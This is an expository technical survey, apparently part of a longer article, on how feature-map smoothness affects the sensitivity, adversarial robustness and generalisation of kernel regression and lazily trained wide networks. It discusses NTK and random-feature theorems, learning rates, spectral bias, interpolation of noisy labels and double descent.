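- The inputs lie on a sphere of radius √d, have mean zero and satisfy a form of isoperimetry.
- The labels are a function of the input plus independent noise of fixed variance.
- The width N is much larger than both n and d.
- The number of examples n is well below d^(3/2).
- The activation is smooth, which admits tanh and smoothed versions of the ReLU but not the ReLU itself.

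If E[σ′(Z)] is not zero for a standard normal Z, the interpolant's sensitivity is at least of order n^(1/6) with high probability. The bound doesn't depend on the width, so adding neurons cannot remove it.

The proof separates the effect of the test input from that of the training data. The fitted function is f(z) = Σᵢ αᵢk_N(z, xᵢ), so its gradient is a weighted sum of the gradients of k_N(z, xᵢ) with respect to z. These n gradients, computed after subtracting from each training feature its mean over the data distribution, form the columns of a d × n matrix that Bombari and colleagues call the interaction matrix. Column i shows how small changes in z alter its similarity to training input i.

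The argument then has three steps. Because the noise in the labels is independent of everything else, the sensitivity is at least proportional to the noise level times the size of the linear map that turns labels into the gradient at z. That map is, in turn, at least as large as the interaction matrix divided by the largest eigenvalue of the centred kernel matrix, up to an error term. And the interaction matrix has a size, measured by the root of the sum of its squared entries, of about

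(E[σ′(Z)])² · √(n/d)

The activation enters through the factor (E[σ′(Z)])². This factor equals κ′(0) in the infinite-width estimate because the derivative of a dual activation is the dual of σ′, and perpendicular inputs give independent normal variables.

The exponent 1/6 comes from comparing two terms. When n is above d, the largest eigenvalue is of order n/d, which with ‖z‖ = √d gives a sensitivity of order d/√n. This falls as n grows because, with more examples than input coordinates, the noise in the linear part of the fit partly averages out. The error term is about √(n/d) and grows with n. The two are equal at n = d^(3/2), where both are n^(1/6). When n is between d and d^(3/2), d/√n is larger than both the error term and n^(1/6). For 784 pixels, d^(3/2) is about 22,000, so with 10,000 images the lower bound is d/√n, which is 7.8 ignoring constants.

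For the NTK, Bombari and colleagues prove a bound in the opposite direction. Their network has one hidden layer with fixed output weights, half of them 1 and half −1. The two halves start with identical hidden weights, so the initial output is zero. This matters because lazy training adds its correction to the initial function, which in a random network would have a gradient of length about √d. The activation is an even function with a Lipschitz derivative. If the number of neurons is at least of order n and at most of order d, then the sensitivity after training is at most of order

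√(nd/p)

up to a logarithm, where p is the number of hidden weights. This matches the universal law, and it settles a conjecture by Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj in the affirmative, for sensitivity instead of the Lipschitz constant. The restriction to at most about d neurons means that the theorem gives bounded sensitivity only when there are no more examples than input coordinates.

The two theorems differ in the activation as well as the model, so they don't by themselves show that the NTK is less sensitive. Bombari and colleagues separated the two factors by training both kinds of model with tanh and with the square function, on Gaussian inputs with 1,000 coordinates and on two classes each from MNIST and from CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs. They used 400, 800 and 1,600 examples. On the Gaussian data, the sensitivity of random features with tanh levelled off as the width grew,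 while with the square it kept falling. The NTK behaved in the same way, and its sensitivity with tanh levelled off about ten times higher than with the square. The gap was still visible on both image datasets. In these tests, the symmetry of the activation therefore affected the sensitivity of both models.

The infinite-width estimate gives similar proportions. For 400 examples with 1,000 coordinates each and random labels of ±1, it predicts a sensitivity of roughly 20 for random features with tanh and 1.3 with the square.

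### Why a rougher feature map can give a flatter fit

Training the hidden weights of a ReLU network turns a Lipschitz feature map into one that isn't, so one would expect the trained model to be more sensitive. The NTK theorem of Bombari and colleagues doesn't directly contradict this, because an activation with a Lipschitz derivative has a Lipschitz NTK feature map on the sphere. The conflict appears with the ReLU and the absolute value, where one can calculate both cases at infinite width. When κ′(0) = 0, as for every even activation, the next term in the expansion of κ determines the gradient at a typical input, and the gradient's length is about √(n/d)·κ″(0)/(κ(1) − κ(0)).

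| Activation | Trained layers | Feature map Lipschitz on the sphere? | Typical sensitivity | n = 100, d = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | output only | yes | 0.73·√n | 7.3 |
| ReLU | both | no | 0.59·√n | 5.9 |
| Absolute value | output only | yes | 1.75·√(n/d) | 0.18 |
| Absolute value | both | no | 1.40·√(n/d) | 0.14 |

In each pair, the model whose feature map is not Lipschitz is less sensitive. Changing the activation from the ReLU to the absolute value has a far greater effect, although both activations have a kink at zero and so give the same kind of feature map.

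Part of the explanation is scale. Multiplying a kernel by 100 makes Lip(φ) ten times larger and the norm of every interpolant ten times smaller, but it doesn't change the interpolant, so Lip(φ) means little without that norm. The rest comes from which features the fit uses. Linear features affect the function across the whole sphere, so fitting noise with them makes it steep everywhere. High-frequency features let the function fit a training point with a narrow local peak. The NTK puts a larger share of its weight on high frequencies than the frozen layer does, so its interpolant relies less on the linear part. With an even activation and no biases, there are no linear features.

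The NTK's unit ball contains steep functions, but their large slopes lie between inputs that are extremely close together. The minimum-norm fit does not need these functions when the training inputs are separated. Around a single training point, the ReLU NTK interpolant has a cone-shaped peak, whose slope is only about 0.2 in the example above. If two training inputs nearly coincide and have opposite labels, any function that fits both must be steep between them.

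The table also does not measure accuracy. The labels are random, and a model whose output at new inputs is close to zero can have a small gradient without being harder to fool. The absolute value is also the same for x and −x.

### Early stopping, close inputs and experiments

In low dimension, a large training set inevitably contains inputs that are close together, and fitting their noisy labels exactly makes the trained function steep near them. Hou, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks*, study this case, with a fixed dimension and a growing number of noisy examples. They prove that the smallest eigenvalue of a deep ReLU network's NTK matrix is proportional to the smallest distance between two training inputs. Among 1,000 random points in a unit square, that distance is around 0.001, while among random images with 784 independent pixels, even the closest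 pair is nearly as far apart as a typical one.

Their measure is the adversarial risk, which is the mean over test inputs of the largest squared error that an attacker can cause by moving the input by at most r. If the true function has Sobolev order q above d/2 and d is at least 2, the best achievable risk is of order

r² + n^(−2q/(2q+d))

The r² term is unavoidable because the true function changes over a distance r. A very wide ReLU network in the lazy regime reaches this rate if gradient descent stops at the right time. Early stopping, like a ridge penalty, keeps the expected norm bounded. Bubeck and Sellke had already suggested early stopping as a possible way around their law, because the law applies only to models that fit below the noise level.

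If training continues until the network fits every label, the adversarial risk of the minimum-norm interpolant is at least of order log(n·r^d), which grows without limit as more training inputs fall within the attacker's reach. The interpolant passes through every noisy label, so the attacker can move the test input to whichever nearby training input has the largest noise. Among 1,000 such inputs, the largest noise is more than three standard deviations. In Hou and colleagues' experiments, the adversarial risk first fell and then rose with training time, on synthetic data with one and five coordinates and on a medical dataset with ten.

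The argument uses nothing specific to kernels. *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* (2026) proves that, for smooth target functions, no interpolating method can avoid the damage, and more training data can make it worse. However, both results are about low dimension. With 784 pixels and r = 0.1, n·r^d is practically zero for any dataset, so the logarithmic bound gives no information.

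The most extensive evidence on images comes from *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026), which tested kernel classifiers and neural networks under attack on several datasets. On Fashion-MNIST and two datasets of handwritten characters, kernel classifiers lost accuracy more slowly under attack than networks with ordinary training. This fits poorly with the idea that kernel interpolants are fragile in high dimension, but the theorems behind that idea assume noisy labels and at most d^(3/2) examples. Fashion-MNIST has few wrong labels and 60,000 training images, almost three times d^(3/2).

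Several of their findings show that Lip(φ) alone reveals little about a trained model's robustness. On KMNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters, with changes of up to 40/255 per pixel, a Gaussian kernel with the logistic loss kept an accuracy of 73.4%. A Gaussian kernel with the squared error kept 12.5%, and a small convolutional network with adversarial training kept 28.0%. The two Gaussian kernel models differed only in how they were fitted and tuned. The logistic version's robustness came with lower accuracy on unaltered images.

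Contrary to what Lip(φ) would suggest, smoother kernels within the Matérn family were less robust, and a shorter length scale, which raises Lip(φ), made the classifiers more robust. The estimate for perpendicular inputs is consistent with this. For the Gaussian kernel on the unit sphere, it gives a typical gradient of √n·γ²/(exp(γ²) − 1), so raising γ from 1 to 2 doubles Lip(φ) but lowers the gradient from 0.58√n to 0.07√n. The output at new inputs also shrinks, so the estimate explains the smaller gradient but not necessarily the better accuracy under attack.

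For random features that imitate the Gaussian kernel, Yadav and colleagues found that robustness rose steadily with the number of features. They see this as evidence against an earlier theoretical result that overparametrisation hurts robustness. Their finding is compatible with the result of Bombari and colleagues, in whose experiments sensitivity also fell with width before levelling off. For Laplace kernel features, standard attacks overestimated robustness because the heavy-tailed weights produce gradients that fluctuate too fast to guide an attacker. An attack that does not use exact gradients reduced accuracy substantially.

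Whether lazily trained networks can be robust remains in dispute. According to *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026), Wang and colleagues proved in 2022 that networks trained in the lazy regime stay vulnerable to attack, which suggests that networks must change their features during training to become robust. The theorems for even activations and for early stopping show that robustness depends on the activation, the training time and the amount of data. Results on adversarial training are also mixed. Hou and colleagues cite a 2019 proof that it can find the most robust weights near the starting point, and a 2025 proof that very long adversarial training of wide networks eventually makes them less robust again.

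## What smoothness says about generalisation

A model generalises well if it is accurate on new examples. In kernel regression, smoothness affects generalisation mainly through the eigenvalues of the kernel and the norm of the fitted function, and the Lipschitz constant of the feature map has a small effect. A smoother feature map may help because a function that changes slowly cannot follow every error in the labels, but when a model fits noisy labels exactly, a rougher feature map can give a smaller test error.

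### A bound without the Lipschitz constant

Consider all functions in an RKHS with norm at most B. Their Rademacher complexity measures how well they can fit pure noise. Give each training input a random sign εᵢ = ±1, find the function whose values agree best with the signs, and average over the signs:

R = E sup (1/n) · Σᵢ εᵢh(xᵢ)

A standard theorem covers losses between 0 and 1 that change no faster than the model's output. With high probability, the test error of every function in the class exceeds its training error by at most 2R plus a term of order 1/√n.

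By the reproducing property, the sum of εᵢh(xᵢ) is the inner product of h with the sum of εᵢφ(xᵢ). The best h points along that vector, so R is B/n times the vector's average length. The cross terms average to zero because the signs are independent, which leaves

R ≤ (B/n) · √(Σᵢ k(xᵢ, xᵢ)) ≈ B · √(E k(x, x)/n)

*What Environment Invariance Identifies* (2026) adds that R is at least this bound divided by √2, so the bound can be tightened by at most a factor of √2.

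The Lipschitz constant does not appear in the bound. With 10,000 examples and k(x, x) = 1, the unit balls of the Gaussian and Laplace kernels both have complexity between 0.007 and 0.01, although the Laplace kernel's feature map is not Lipschitz. The kernel that equals 1 for every pair of inputs can express only constants, and its unit ball has complexity 0.008. The kernel that equals 1 for identical inputs and 0 for all others can fit any labels but predicts 0 for every new input, and its unit ball has complexity 0.01. The kernels differ more in the norm they need to fit the labels. This last kernel needs norm √n = 100 to fit labels of ±1, which raises R to 1 and makes the bound useless.

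Smoothness therefore affects the bound through the norm needed to fit the data. A smooth kernel fits the data with a small norm if similar inputs have similar targets. If the labels are noisy, the norm of the interpolant grows at least like √n, and the bound is uninformative.

Limiting the Lipschitz constant of the functions gives a much weaker guarantee than limiting their norm. If the training inputs are at least δ apart, then for every pattern of signs, some function with Lipschitz constant C takes the values ±Cδ/2 with those signs, so the complexity of this class is at least Cδ/2. Among 60,000 random unit vectors with 784 coordinates, the closest pair is about 1.2 apart, so the complexity is at least 0.6C. The complexity of an RKHS ball is of order 1/√n in any dimension.

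Lip(φ) does appear in one simple guarantee, for noise-free targets tᵢ = h(xᵢ) with h in the RKHS. The error of the minimum-norm interpolant f at x is then at most ‖h‖ times the noise-free Bayesian standard deviation, and the earlier bound on that deviation gives

|h(x) − f(x)| ≤ ‖h‖ · Lip(φ) · (distance from x to the nearest training input)

That distance averages 0.018 for 10,000 random inputs on the ordinary sphere, but it is about 1.3 for the 60,000 random vectors above, which makes the guarantee vacuous.

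Trained networks need a different measure, because their hidden weights move. Lei and Xie (2026), in *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks*, bound the complexity of a network with one hidden layer by two terms. One is the RKHS bound for the network's initial random features. The other is proportional to the Lipschitz constant of the activation and to the sum over neurons of |vⱼ| times the distance wⱼ has moved. In lazy training with |vⱼ| = 1/√N, each neuron moves by about 1/√N, so the sum stays near 1 at any width. If the sum used the length of wⱼ instead of the distance, it would grow like √N. In their experiments, the resulting error bound was below 1 even for heavily overparameterised networks, unlike many earlier bounds.

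### Learning rates

The RKHS bound is the same for all functions of the same norm. Finer results use the kernel's eigenvalues. *Local Rademacher complexities* shows how to compute the complexity of only those functions in the unit ball that have a small error, and this complexity depends on the eigenvalues.

A short calculation for ridge regression gives the same rates. Suppose the labels carry noise of variance τ². Ridge regression in effect fits only the directions whose eigenvalues exceed λ, and each of them adds about τ²/n to the error. If the RKHS on an m-dimensional sphere has Sobolev order r, the i-th largest eigenvalue is of order i^(−2r/m), so about λ^(−m/(2r)) of them exceed λ. The penalty itself causes an error of at most λ‖h‖² for a target h in the RKHS. The total is of order

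λ‖h‖² + τ² · λ^(−m/(2r))/n

The two terms are equal, up to constants, when λ = n^(−2r/(2r+m)), and the excess error is then of the same order. No method can guarantee a faster rate for targets of order r.

For ReLU networks with biases, the orders from the earlier Sobolev table give these exponents:

| Input coordinates d | Frozen hidden layer: order of target | Exponent | All layers trained (NTK): order of target | Exponent |
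|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4/5 | 1 | 2/3 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 5/7 | 1.5 | 3/5 |
| 10 | 6 | 4/7 | 5 | 10/19 |
| 784 | 393 | 0.501 | 392 | 0.500 |

*Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent Methods with Deep Neural Networks* (2026) gives the eigenvalue decay of the two-layer ReLU NTK as i^(−d/(d−1)), which also leads to the rate 3/5 for d = 3. Ignoring constants, reaching an excess error of 0.01 with d = 3 requires about 630 examples at the rate 5/7 and 2,200 at the rate 3/5.

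The two exponents apply to different targets, and a function of order 2.5 is easier to learn than one of order 1.5, so the exponents don't show that the smoother kernel learns faster. The exponents near 1/2 in high dimension are also misleading, because they assume a smoothness that grows with m. For a target of fixed order 2 on the sphere in 784 dimensions, the exponent is 4/787, so halving the error takes about 2¹⁹⁷ times as much data.

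A fair comparison uses the same target for both kernels. *On the Optimality of Misspecified Kernel Ridge Regression* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) proves that on a bounded region a kernel of order r learns a target of order q at the best possible rate, n^(−2q/(2q+m)), for every q between 0 and 2r. The target may lie outside the RKHS or even be unbounded. Only the penalty λ has to change, to order n^(−2r/(2q+m)).

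For a target of order 1.5 on the ordinary sphere and 10,000 examples, the NTK needs λ of about 0.004 and the frozen-layer kernel needs about 0.0001. In both cases about 40 eigenvalues exceed λ, so both regressions fit roughly the first 40 spherical harmonics and discard the others. The Lipschitz property of one feature map does not affect the rate.

The smoother kernel has an advantage only for very smooth targets, because the convergence rate of ridge regression stops improving once the target's order q exceeds twice the kernel's order r. On the ordinary sphere, this limit is order 3 for the NTK and order 5 for the frozen layer. For a target of order 5, the exponents are 0.75 for the NTK and 0.83 for the frozen layer. *Convergence of Gaussian process regression* (2021) reaches the same condition, that the kernel's order must be at least half the target's.

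### Spectral bias and the match between kernel and target

Since gradient descent in the lazy regime takes a time proportional to 1/μ to learn a component with eigenvalue μ, it learns low frequencies first, which researchers call spectral bias. *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I* (2026) notes that the delay for high frequencies is polynomial in the frequency for ReLU networks and exponential for infinitely smooth activations. On the circle one can calculate it:

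| Kernel | Feature map Lipschitz? | Time to learn cos 20θ, relative to cos 2θ |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, hidden layer frozen | yes | 17,700 |
| ReLU, both layers trained (NTK) | no | 307 |
| Gaussian, γ = 1 | yes | 3 × 10²³ |

With the Gaussian kernel, gradient descent will never learn cos 20θ in practice, although the function has a finite norm. This hurts generalisation if the target contains cos 20θ, but helps if only the noise does. Holzmüller and Schölpple suggest that one can adjust the spectral bias by choosing an activation with a different smoothness.

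The number of examples matters in a similar way. Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression*, derived a formula for the average excess error of kernel regression. Let μᵢ be the eigenvalues and aᵢ the coefficients of the target in the eigenfunctions. First find the threshold η that solves

η = λ + (η/n) · Σᵢ μᵢ/(η + μᵢ)

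and then compute

g = (1/n) · Σᵢ (μᵢ/(η + μᵢ))²

excess error = (Σᵢ aᵢ²(η/(η + μᵢ))² + τ²g)/(1 − g)

The threshold η falls as n grows. Apart from the common factor 1/(1 − g), a component whose eigenvalue is ten times η contributes 0.8% of its squared size to the error, and one whose eigenvalue is a tenth of η contributes 83%. The formula contains only the eigenvalues, the target's coefficients, the noise and the penalty, so the slope of the feature map matters only through its effect on these.

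Two targets of equal size can therefore need very different amounts of data if one lies along the leading eigenfunctions and the other does not. Canatar and colleagues tested this with the two-layer NTK on handwritten digits. The eigenvalues were almost the same for telling 0 from 1 as for telling 8 from 9, but the first task had more of its target in the leading eigenfunctions, and its error fell faster. The formula closely matched the measured error curves.

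In *On Kernel Eigen-alignments of KRR*, Liu, Fokoue and colleagues (2026) kept the kernel matrix fixed and varied the target instead. The test error rose steadily as they moved the target from the leading eigenvectors to the trailing ones, but they could always bring the training error near zero. A full-rank kernel matrix can fit any labels, so a good fit to the training data is weak evidence that the kernel suits the task.

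### Fitting noisy labels exactly

With λ = 0, the model interpolates the data, noise included. For eigenvalues that fall like i^(−2r/m), the sums in the formula become integrals as n grows, and g tends to 1 − m/(2r). The part of the excess error that comes from noise then tends to

τ² · (2r/m − 1)

Mallinar and colleagues obtained this limit in 2022 and called such overfitting tempered, because the error neither vanishes nor grows without bound. For ReLU networks with biases, the limit is 3τ²/m if the hidden layers are frozen and τ²/m if all layers train, even though training all layers gives the rougher feature map.

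The formula is not a theorem in this setting. Its derivation in effect treats eigenfunction values as independent Gaussian variables, which is a poor description in low dimension. For the Laplace kernel on a line, the interpolant is nearly straight between close neighbours. At a fraction u of the way between two training inputs, its noise therefore has variance of about τ²((1 − u)² + u²), which averages 2τ²/3 over u, while the formula predicts τ².

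For the frozen ReLU layer on the circle, the formula predicts an error of 3τ², but the actual error is larger because the kernel is smooth. The interpolant behaves like a cubic spline, whose slope cannot jump. Two training inputs that are unusually close together and have different noise force a steep slope between them, so the curve overshoots on both sides. As n grows, the closest pairs get closer relative to the typical spacing, and the error grows.

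*Mind the spikes* (Haas, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2023) gives a rigorous version. In fixed dimension, for every kernel on the sphere that depends only on x·y and has a Sobolev space as its RKHS, the expected excess error stays above a positive multiple of τ² however large n is. This covers both ReLU kernels. The bound also applies to ridge regression with λ below order n^(−2r/m), roughly the size of the n-th eigenvalue. For the NTK on the ordinary sphere with 10,000 examples, this threshold is about 10⁻⁶, far below 0.004, the best λ for a target in its RKHS.

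A function with moderate derivatives that fits a noisy label at a training input is wrong by a constant amount in a neighbourhood of that input with volume about 1/n. The errors over all n neighbourhoods add up to a constant. Haas and colleagues extend this to functions that only partly fit the noise, provided their norm is comparable to that of the minimum-norm interpolant.

Harmless overfitting is still possible if the function has very large derivatives. Suppose a smooth kernel is given an added spike of height nλ, so narrow that it is practically zero between any two training inputs. The spike changes the kernel matrix from K to K + nλI, but leaves the kernel between a new input and the training inputs unchanged unless the new input is very close to one of them. The minimum-norm interpolant of the new kernel is therefore the ridge regression solution of the old one, plus a thin spike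 at each training input that brings the function to the noisy label. The closest pair among n random inputs in m dimensions is about n^(−2/m) apart, and the spikes must be narrower than that. Haas and colleagues prove that such an interpolant can attain the optimal rate up to a factor of log²n.

These functions are extremely steep, yet they predict new examples as well as the best smooth ones. They are not robust, though, because an attacker can move an input onto a spike. Adding a narrow Laplace spike to a Laplace kernel doesn't change the RKHS as a set of functions. Haas and colleagues conclude that kernels with the same function space can generalise very differently, and that it is too simple to infer from equal function spaces that depth does not matter for wide networks.

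They also applied the idea to networks by adding a small, fast oscillation, about 0.014 · sin(100u + π/4), to the ReLU. They trained networks with 20,000 hidden neurons on 15 noisy points on the circle. The ordinary ReLU network overfitted harmfully, while the network with the oscillation fitted every label and came close to the best possible test error.

### High dimension and double descent

When the input dimension d is large, ordinary kernels already behave somewhat as if they had a spike. Suppose the inputs are random unit vectors and n lies between d and d². Different inputs are then nearly perpendicular, so the features of degree 2 and above contribute almost only to the diagonal of the kernel matrix. For the frozen ReLU layer, scaled so that k(x, x) = 1, they add 0.18 to the diagonal, which acts like a ridge penalty with nλ = 0.18 on the constant and linear features. The NTK puts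 more weight on high degrees, so its built-in penalty is nearly twice as strong relative to its linear part.

The noise therefore adds little error. For d = 784 and n = 20,000, the formula of Canatar and colleagues gives an excess error from noise of about 9% of τ² for the frozen layer and 7% for the NTK, without an explicit penalty. However, at this sample size kernel regression learns only the constant and linear parts of the target, because components of degree 2 need on the order of d² examples, or about 600,000. Real images are far from uniform on a sphere, and a kernel can learn more from them than this estimate suggests.

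The built-in penalty may also explain a claim by Liu and colleagues that the ridge parameter hardly matters unless the target lies along trailing eigenvectors. They focus on kernels h(x·y) in high dimension, where the high-degree features already regularise the fit. In a fixed dimension with noisy labels, however, the ridge parameter determines whether the excess error vanishes.

Noise can also make the error rise as data are added. The simplest case has N eigenvalues of equal size and no others, which is linear regression on N uncorrelated features. For a target of size 1 and λ = 0, Canatar and colleagues find an excess error of

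1 − n/N + τ² · n/(N − n) for n < N

τ² · N/(n − N) for n > N

With N = 1,000 features and noise variance τ² = 0.1, the error is 0.6 at n = 500 examples, 9.9 at 990 and 0.1 at 2,000. At n = N, exactly one set of weights fits the training data. Near this point, the fit greatly amplifies the noise because some combinations of features hardly vary in the training data. A ridge penalty suppresses the peak in the error.

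Mei and Montanari proved in 2019 that random-feature regression has the same peak as the width N varies, with n, N and d growing in proportion. Without a penalty, the test error diverges at N = n and then falls again as the layer widens, a pattern known as double descent. When the noise is weak, the error is lowest at infinite width. The gradient of the fitted function also peaks at N = n, as in Dohmatob's experiments, so the function is steepest where the test error is highest.

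### Bounds from the random network

The random network itself provides another route to generalisation bounds. Treat the NNGP as a prior over functions, classify by the sign of F(x), and let P(U) be the probability that a draw gives every training label correctly. A function with error rate above ε fits n independent examples with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. Averaged over training sets, the draws that are both this bad and consistent with the data therefore have a total probability of at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. Conditioning on the training labels divides this by P(U). So, up to logarithmic terms for the confidence level, most draws that fit the data have an error rate of at most about

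1 − P(U)^(1/n)

This is a PAC-Bayes bound, which combines a prior with a guarantee that holds for most training sets. If all 2ⁿ labellings are equally likely, the bound on the error is 1/2, no better than guessing. With 10,000 examples, P(U) = exp(−1000) is enough to bound the error at about 10%.

In 2018, Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis argued that random networks are strongly biased towards simple functions, so the labels of real datasets have a much higher P(U) than random labels. They estimated P(U) from the NNGP and obtained fairly tight error bounds that followed the true error on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

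The smoothness of the feature map matters in this argument. A randomly drawn network gives two inputs different labels with probability equal to the angle between their feature vectors divided by π. For inputs 10 degrees apart, this is about 5% with one hidden ReLU layer. A smoother map puts more probability on labellings in which neighbouring inputs share a label.

The same calculation counts against a general bias towards simplicity. In the deep chaotic tanh network with σ_w² = 4, any two different inputs, however close, have correlation 0.26, so a randomly drawn network gives them different labels with probability 42%. If half the labels are positive, P(U) is then about 2⁻ⁿ and the bound is vacuous. The bias depends on the activation, the depth and the scale of the weights.

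The bound also applies to functions drawn at random from those that fit the data, and lazily trained networks are Bayesian draws of this kind only if their hidden weights stay frozen. *Generalization Through the Lens of Leave-One-Out Error* (Bachmann, Hofmann and Lucchi, 2022) lists the restriction to randomised networks as one of the main limits of existing bounds, and the looseness of many of them as another.

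They propose to estimate the test error instead. The leave-one-out error trains on all examples but one, tests on the one left out and averages over the choice. For kernel regression there is no need to retrain, since the error on example i after leaving it out is

(tᵢ − ĥ(xᵢ))/(1 − Aᵢᵢ), with A = K(K + nλI)⁻¹

For the interpolant, the leave-one-out error at the i-th training input is αᵢ divided by the i-th diagonal entry of K⁻¹. For two training inputs with kernel value 0.99, this is 0.01 if the targets are both 1, and 1.99 in absolute value if they are 1 and −1. The training error is zero in both cases, but only in the second does fitting one input give a poor prediction at the other. In experiments with the NTK, the leave-one-out error followed the test error through double descent and through training on random labels.

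### Measured accuracy and steepness

If Lipschitz feature maps helped in practice, the NNGP kernel of a ReLU network should outperform its NTK. In a large 2020 study on image data, mostly CIFAR-10, Lee and colleagues found that it often did. This is consistent with Lipschitz feature maps helping, but the two kernels also have different eigenvalues, and the experiments do not show which difference explains the result. In the same study, kernel methods outperformed finite fully connected networks but did worse than finite convolutional networks.

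Trained convolutional networks, which can adapt their features to the images, still outperformed kernels in later work. In 2020, Shankar and colleagues designed a simple convolutional network that reached 96% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while a kernel built from the same operations reached 90%. In 2023, Adlam and colleagues raised kernel accuracy to 91.2% by enlarging the training set twentyfold with altered copies of the images.

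The steepness of a trained network can be measured directly. In *On the Lipschitz Constant of Deep Networks and Double Descent*, Gamba, Azizpour and Björkman (2023) trained convolutional networks, residual networks and vision transformers of many widths on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, in some cases with up to 20% of the training labels corrupted. They used no weight decay or batch normalisation, so that width would be the main influence. At each training image they computed the largest factor by which the network stretches a small change to the image, then took the root mean square over all images. This gives a lower bound on the network's Lipschitz constant.

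The steepness and the test error both rose with width until the network was just large enough to classify all training images correctly, and then fell. An upper bound on the Lipschitz constant, the product of the layers' largest stretch factors, also peaked near that width, as did the steepness at test images and at random noise. During training, networks near that width kept getting steeper as they slowly fitted the last labels. Much wider networks fitted the data quickly and then changed little, ending closer to their starting weights.

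These results show only a correlation between a trained network's steepness and its test error. A network that can barely fit its labels has to bend sharply to do so, which would raise both quantities without either causing the other. The correlation can also fail, as it did on the 15 noisy points used by Haas and colleagues, where an oscillating network's function had sharp spikes but generalised better than the smoother fit of the ordinary ReLU network.
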